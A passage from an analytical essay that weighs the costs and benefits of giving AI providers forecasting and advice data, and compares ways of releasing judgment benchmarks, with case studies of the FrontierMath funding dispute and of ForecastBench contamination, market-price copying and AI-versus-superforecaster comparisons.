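- *c* is the cost of collecting and sharing the data, including any loss of privacy.

Suppose *a* is 4, *b* is 1, *v* is 1, *w* is 2, *T* is 1 year and *c* is 0.5. The value is 1 × (4 − 2) − 0.5 = 1.5, so sharing does more good than harm. Changing one number at a time reverses the conclusion at these points:

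| What changes | Starting value | Sharing does net harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in advice (*a*) | 4 | Below 2.5 |
| Improvement in agents (*b*) | 1 | Above 1.75 |
| Value of better advice (*v*) | 1 | Below 0.625 |
| Harm from abler agents (*w*) | 2 | Above 3.5 |
| Years gained (*T*) | 1 | Below 0.25 |
| Cost of sharing (*c*) | 0.5 | Above 2 |

The type of data affects *a* and *b*. Experts' corrections to long-term plans might improve advice by 4 points and agents by 3, which gives a value of −2.5. Fact checks might improve advice by 2 points and agents by 0.2, which gives a value of 1.1. Sharing the fact checks is better, even though they improve advice half as much.

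People also disagree about *w*, and better measurements of a dataset wouldn't settle that. Lee and colleagues seem to regard more capable agents as a benefit, which makes *w* negative. If *w* is −2, sharing is worthwhile even when the data doesn't improve advice. Someone who thinks each improvement in agents brings a takeover closer might set *w* at 4 or much higher, and would then oppose sharing the same dataset.

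If the harm from better agents outweighs the benefit of better advice, sharing is a bad idea whatever the value of *T*, the time gained. A small *T* makes both the benefit and the harm smaller. *T* is probably close to zero for ordinary forecasting questions, because a provider can cheaply generate them itself, so sharing them changes little. *T* could be much larger for records of real decisions that took years to play out. Those records are close to the data Forethought most wants people to collect, so the balance between *a* and *b* matters most for them.

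So far, the example has assumed that sharing brings both improvements forward by the same amount. But the advice might have improved soon anyway, for example because a startup added better search and instructions to an existing model. If sharing brings the better advice forward by only three months but the better agents by a year, the value is (0.25 × 4) − (1 × 2) − 0.5 = −1.5. If providers are already working hard on the agents, so that sharing brings them forward by only three months but the advice by a year, the value is (1 × 4) − (0.25 × 2) − 0.5 = 3.

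Forecasting currently looks more like the startup case. Alexander paid the startup FutureSearch $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, so people who want good forecasts don't have to wait for a general model to learn the skill. But most people won't buy a specialized service, and they would benefit from better forecasts in the assistant they already use.

The value of better advice also depends on whether people follow it. Alexander's own movement is spending heavily to bring about a US–China treaty to slow AI development. When he asked two AI forecasters about such a treaty, they put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably outside their expertise and kept his hopes, though he admitted this looked bad in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust AI forecasts.

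The least certain number is *b*, because no published experiment appears to have measured how forecasting training affects coding or office work.

### Do Finnveden's two conditions still hold?

Finnveden wanted to avoid work that would soon stop mattering, so he required that more computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem and that companies didn't already have strong incentives to solve it. In 2024 he thought AI-written forecasting questions met both conditions.

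#### More computing power

The method has done well by this standard, because it turns computing power into training data. Lee and colleagues suggest adding questions from economic databases that contain around a billion data series. But no forecasting system keeps its advantage for long. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus estimated that adding special instructions and tools to a model helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind the specialized systems.

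Much of that progress comes without any special effort on forecasting. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 results from ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Models' accuracy was strongly correlated with the estimated computing power used to pretrain them. This doesn't prove that computing power caused the improvement, since newer models also had better data. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) also gives growing computation much of the credit, and he thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the models couldn't compete with those forecasters.

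A dataset that improves forecasts today may therefore add little to next year's model. Finnveden anticipated this and thought short-lived projects could still be useful, because they teach people skills and alert decision-makers to what AI can do. Neither benefit requires giving the data to a provider.

#### Commercial incentives

Ordinary forecasting no longer meets the second condition. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists systems from xAI and Google DeepMind among those it can't statistically distinguish from superforecasters. The comparison extrapolates from people's 2024 forecasts, which makes the result less certain, but it clearly shows that large AI companies are interested in forecasting. Several startups sell forecasts, and traders have an obvious reason to pay for them. Forethought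 now says that the appetite for investment in forecasting "probably already exists".

The submissions may use search tools or combine several models, so they aren't evidence that xAI or Google trains its general models on forecasting. But they suggest that either company could get the data quickly if it wanted to, which makes *T* small. Donated work could even displace commercial work. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* warns that the market may invest less in an application when outsiders invest in it. 80,000 Hours replies that a few months can still matter, for example if tools for verifying agreements arrive just before the first dangerous systems do.

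#### What the market may neglect

Other kinds of judgment meet Finnveden's conditions better. One is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a policy would affect crime if a government adopted it. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary forecasting questions. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best people. They are testing AI on a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts, but a policy adviser needs more evidence that they work.

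Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and Alexander lists this among their failures. Finnveden's argument depends heavily on people having accurate beliefs about advanced AI, so better election forecasts would do little to support it unless the skill carried over to forecasts about AI.

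Long-range forecasts are harder still, because nobody can wait decades for the outcomes. Finnveden suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, perhaps 30 years ago, and testing which kinds of reasoning predict what happened next. Forethought also recommends models with strict historical cutoffs. The developer would have to sort old documents by date and keep later knowledge out of any synthetic text. It could get a series of such models from one training run by feeding in the data in chronological order, but it would have to commit to this order before the run began. Finnveden therefore wants smaller trials first, to check that the order doesn't make the models worse.

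## Should test sets for judgment be published or withheld?

Publishing the questions from a good test of forecasting or advice risks contamination, which makes scores unreliable. Developers may also use the test to train better models, which is a harm only to people who don't want general models to improve this way.

Publishing a test can make scores misleading, and it can give providers a pattern for training data. Either harm can happen without the other. Suppose a nonprofit publishes 300 questions about policy, with answers. One provider copies the page along with the rest of the web, and its next model memorizes a quarter of the answers. If the model would otherwise have gotten 60% right, it now scores 70% (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60%). The score is misleading because the model is hardly any better at policy. Another provider removes the 300 questions from its data, then pays experts to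 write 3,000 similar ones and trains on those. Removing the questions keeps the score a fair measure of how well the model handles such questions, but the test has still served as a pattern for training.

### Six ways to release a test

| Option | Does the score stay reliable? | Does the test stay out of training? | Can others repeat the results? | Can outsiders find errors? | What small researchers get |
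|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | No | No | Yes | Yes | Free use of everything |
| Release with a marker string | Only if developers filter it out | Only if developers filter it out | Yes | Yes | Free use of everything |
| Public sample, private held-out set | Yes, on the private part | Only the private part | Only on the sample | Only in the sample | Practice material, but no official score without help |
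| Private set run by the evaluator | Yes, unless the questions leak | Mostly | No | Hardly | A score only if the evaluator agrees to test them |
| Delayed release | Until release | Until release | Later | Later | Old questions |
| Questions about the future | Yes, until they resolve | Not after they resolve | No, because the news has moved on | Yes, if the organizer publishes the records | Usually free entry, but a long wait for results |

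A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random code that test creators put in every file of a test, with a request that developers drop any document containing it from their training data. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks, popularized the idea. The string is easy to add, and developers can find it with a simple text search. If a model can reproduce the code, its training data included a document containing it, though that document may have only discussed the code and not been part of the test.

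A canary string works only if developers filter out pages that contain it and copies of the test keep it. Someone who posts ten of the questions on a blog will probably leave it out. In 2023, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had been accidentally mixed into GPT-4's training data, and excluded the benchmark from its reported results. Filtering web pages also doesn't stop a team from deliberately downloading the test to build RL tasks.

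Delayed release lets outsiders check old results, but by then the scores may have influenced what people bought or believed. It works best when the test's developers keep writing new questions, which is expensive.

### A small public test with a private one planned

*epistemic·bench* is an open benchmark of seven habits, including calibration, resistance to flattery and clarity. Its public version has 148 questions, with 14 to 30 for each habit. The site labels its model scores "demo", so they aren't real results. The maintainers plan to run a private held-out set themselves and treat its scores as official.

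A private set of the same size would not reliably show whether a developer had trained on the public one. The flattery test has 20 questions. If a model resists flattery 80% of the time, chance alone could produce a gap of 25 percentage points between its scores on two sets of 20. The private set would need several hundred questions to reveal a moderate amount of memorization.

Publishing the scoring method creates a problem even if the test set is large and private. The clarity score penalizes vague words and sentences that take back an earlier claim, so a developer could train a model to avoid both and raise its score even on questions it had never seen. But if the maintainers kept the method secret, users would have little reason to trust the scores.

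### What leaks when a private test goes through an API

To test a model that runs on a provider's servers, an evaluator must send the questions to the provider. A group that tests models from five companies this way has given its private questions to all five, and depends on their promises not to train on the questions.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an even less private test. The API kept timing out, so staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The 48 problems included 20 that Epoch was keeping from OpenAI. If someone did this from a personal account without opting out, OpenAI's terms would allow the company to train on the conversations.

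The evaluator normally keeps the correct answers, but how much this helps depends on the subject. A provider that wanted the answers to math problems would have to pay mathematicians or solve them some other way, while for forecasting questions it would only have to wait. For a policy memo, the hidden rubric may be the most valuable part of the test. The provider also receives the rubric if its own model does the grading, or if the evaluator shares the whole test, as customers did for OpenAI's free evaluation runs.

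An evaluator can avoid the leak entirely by running open models on its own machines. Even then, a private test may leak through the material it was built from, as Cursor found when an old copy of its code got into Grok 4.5's training data.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, but the dispute over it is the best-documented one about a provider having access to a supposedly private test. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contributors had to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid emailing about the problems. Many people believed that no AI company could see the problems.

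On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. A contractor then complained in the forum post that mathematicians had worked on the test without knowing who was paying for it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had both the problems and the solutions, apart from a planned held-out set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI didn't mention OpenAI's ownership and access. It also acknowledged that the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors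 that an AI company was the sponsor.

Fortune (2025) quotes Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, saying there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. Forum members urged him to get it in writing. One contributor replied that a written agreement wouldn't be very reassuring either, since it was unclear how anyone would check that OpenAI was keeping to it.

Other commenters thought the main problem was that OpenAI could use its copy to choose between training methods, which a ban on training did not address. It could score dozens of small experimental models, while an outside evaluator might report only one score for each finished model. One commenter thought some mathematicians had probably contributed in order to warn the world about dangerous abilities, but had helped OpenAI develop them faster.

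#### Was the held-out set really held out?

Besiroglu first wrote as if a held-out set already existed, but the group's lead mathematician said they were still developing it. The January statement clarified that OpenAI would receive 50 new problems without their solutions.

The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this the illusion of a held-out set. OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, just as Epoch AI could, while OpenAI's competitors couldn't even see the problem statements without OpenAI's written permission. He was right that this made the protection weaker than the term "held-out" suggests, but he had no evidence that OpenAI had bought any solutions.

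In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI said it had tuned this version for speed, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The lower score shows that the December figure was a poor guide to the product people could use. It is only weak evidence of cheating, because a model that had memorized the solutions would probably still have known many of them after that tuning.

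Later results allow a more direct check. If OpenAI's models had memorized solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

| Model | Difficulty | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4, the hardest | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

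On Tier 4, the models did much better on the problems that Epoch AI had withheld, perhaps because those were easier. Epoch AI withheld both the problem statements and the solutions for this tier, which answers most of Romer's objection, though problems can still leak through testing. On Tiers 1–3, the models did better on the problems that weren't withheld, which is more suspicious, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no statistically significant difference in either case. With only 53 problems held out, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

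These figures make large-scale memorization unlikely. They can't show whether OpenAI used the problems to choose between training methods, because a method that made the model better at mathematics would raise its scores on both sets.

#### Errors, and what changed afterwards

Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to find errors in FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. By then, people had been citing FrontierMath scores for a year and a half. Public tests can have serious errors too, but thousands of people can look for them, whereas outsiders could see only 12 of FrontierMath's problems.

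Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they began. It alone owns its next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of published problems that nobody has solved. Each comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, any party can buy access to the verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026.

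This is fairer to OpenAI's competitors, but it doesn't keep the test out of training. A developer could use a verifier as the grader in RL, at least on versions of the problem that its model can sometimes solve.

In August the group went further with a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom published all the statements in *FrontierMath Erdős*, since there were no complete solutions for a model to memorize. Epoch AI records that mathematicians and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, so future models may have those solutions in their training data.

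### ForecastBench and questions about the future

ForecastBench applies the same idea to judgment by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it in rounds of 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and half are "dataset questions" that software generates from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. Entrants submit probabilities, and the leaderboard changes as events unfold.

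Epoch AI describes the benchmark as having no risk of contamination, because the outcomes aren't known when models make their forecasts. That's correct for the current round, but the institute publishes resolved questions and past forecasts under a license that allows reuse, so a developer could train on them much as Thinking Machines trained on Prophet Arena.

The dataset questions are even easier to practice on because they follow fixed templates, so a developer can generate as many similar questions as it likes from the same public databases. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that this has turned a blind test into an open-book exercise for AI teams. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it describes the incentive accurately.

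The rules also allow fine-tuned models. In July 2026, Torchcast, a company that combines commercial models with ones it has trained itself, held the top three places on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. The institute reports no sign that Torchcast trained on old ForecastBench questions. If it did, its score would still accurately measure how well it forecasts such questions, but would be a less reliable indication of how well it would forecast other kinds of events, such as a coup.

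#### Copying the market price

Each market question also comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a model can do well by repeating other people's judgment. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses the published records to work out how much this matters. ForecastBench's scale gives 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Submitting the price shown would score about 70.9. The institute's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it exactly. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was demonstrably better. The superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI came closest to beating it.

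An outsider could do this analysis only because the institute publishes so much, including its scoring code. FrontierMath's secrecy made such a check impossible.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. By then, Cassi AI's system had also become the first named entry to rank above superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like judgment.

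For each system, the institute calculated the probability that chance would produce a result at least as extreme if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This probability was 41% for Cassi AI, 15% and 16% for two xAI entries, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a real difference could also have gone undetected. The institute considers the results more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI being ahead.

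Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects most strongly to how the comparison measured human forecasters. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and have never faced the questions that today's systems answer. They also worked mostly alone, although Good Judgment says experiments show that teams do better. Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 people to each question and lets them revise their forecasts, while the study assigned about three.

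Dominus's figures show how little human data there is. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Their published score on those questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The score fell because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, so scores from different months aren't comparable. This adjustment doesn't explain why an AI system overtook the humans, because it applies to AI systems too.

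Good Judgment also objects to the mix of questions. ForecastBench counts "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" as a market question, although anyone can approach it with a table of temperatures. Government and business clients more often ask about unfamiliar situations with little data. Dominus tested a narrower concern, whether the humans had gotten an unusual share of questions on which the market was uncertain. Correcting for this made almost no difference, but the test did not address whether ForecastBench measures the forecasting that clients need.

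Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's competitions as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", but this year's results don't support that claim. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The results make rough parity on short-term questions more believable, despite the flaws in ForecastBench's comparison.

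The institute planned three changes for fall 2026: a new round with superforecasters, updated dataset questions, and questions answered with a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no probability. New human forecasts would fix the most obvious weakness for a while. Good Judgment also wants the human forecasters to work in teams, update their forecasts, and answer questions proposed by decision-makers. The updated dataset questions may make practice on the old templates less useful until developers learn the new ones.

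### Choosing for a purpose

A group that wants general models to become better advisers should publish most of its test, with the answers or rubrics, and keep a held-out set to measure progress. A marker string is worth adding to anything meant only for testing, but it makes little sense on the part the group wants developers to train on.

To compare commercial products, an independent evaluator needs a private test set that no provider owns and a public sample that shows what the questions are like. The evaluator can replace some questions each year and publish the ones it retires, so that errors don't stay hidden for as long as FrontierMath's did. Contributors should know who is paying and who has access before they write any questions.

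People who worry about helping autonomous agents have a stronger reason to keep a test private and release scores only for finished models. These measures offer limited protection. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, points out that a laboratory might happen to buy an RL environment much like a hidden benchmark, because original tests are hard to design.

A product maker that only wants to check its own assistant does not need to publish anything. It can keep data sharing off, ask for zero data retention, and grade the answers on its own machines.

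Live questions are the best way to measure forecasting ability, preferably with people answering them at the same time. Withholding the questions after they resolve would do little to prevent spillover, since providers can easily generate their own. Forecasters' written reasoning is much harder to replace. A platform that doesn't want to train general models could publish its questions, outcomes and probabilities for others to check, and keep the reasoning private.
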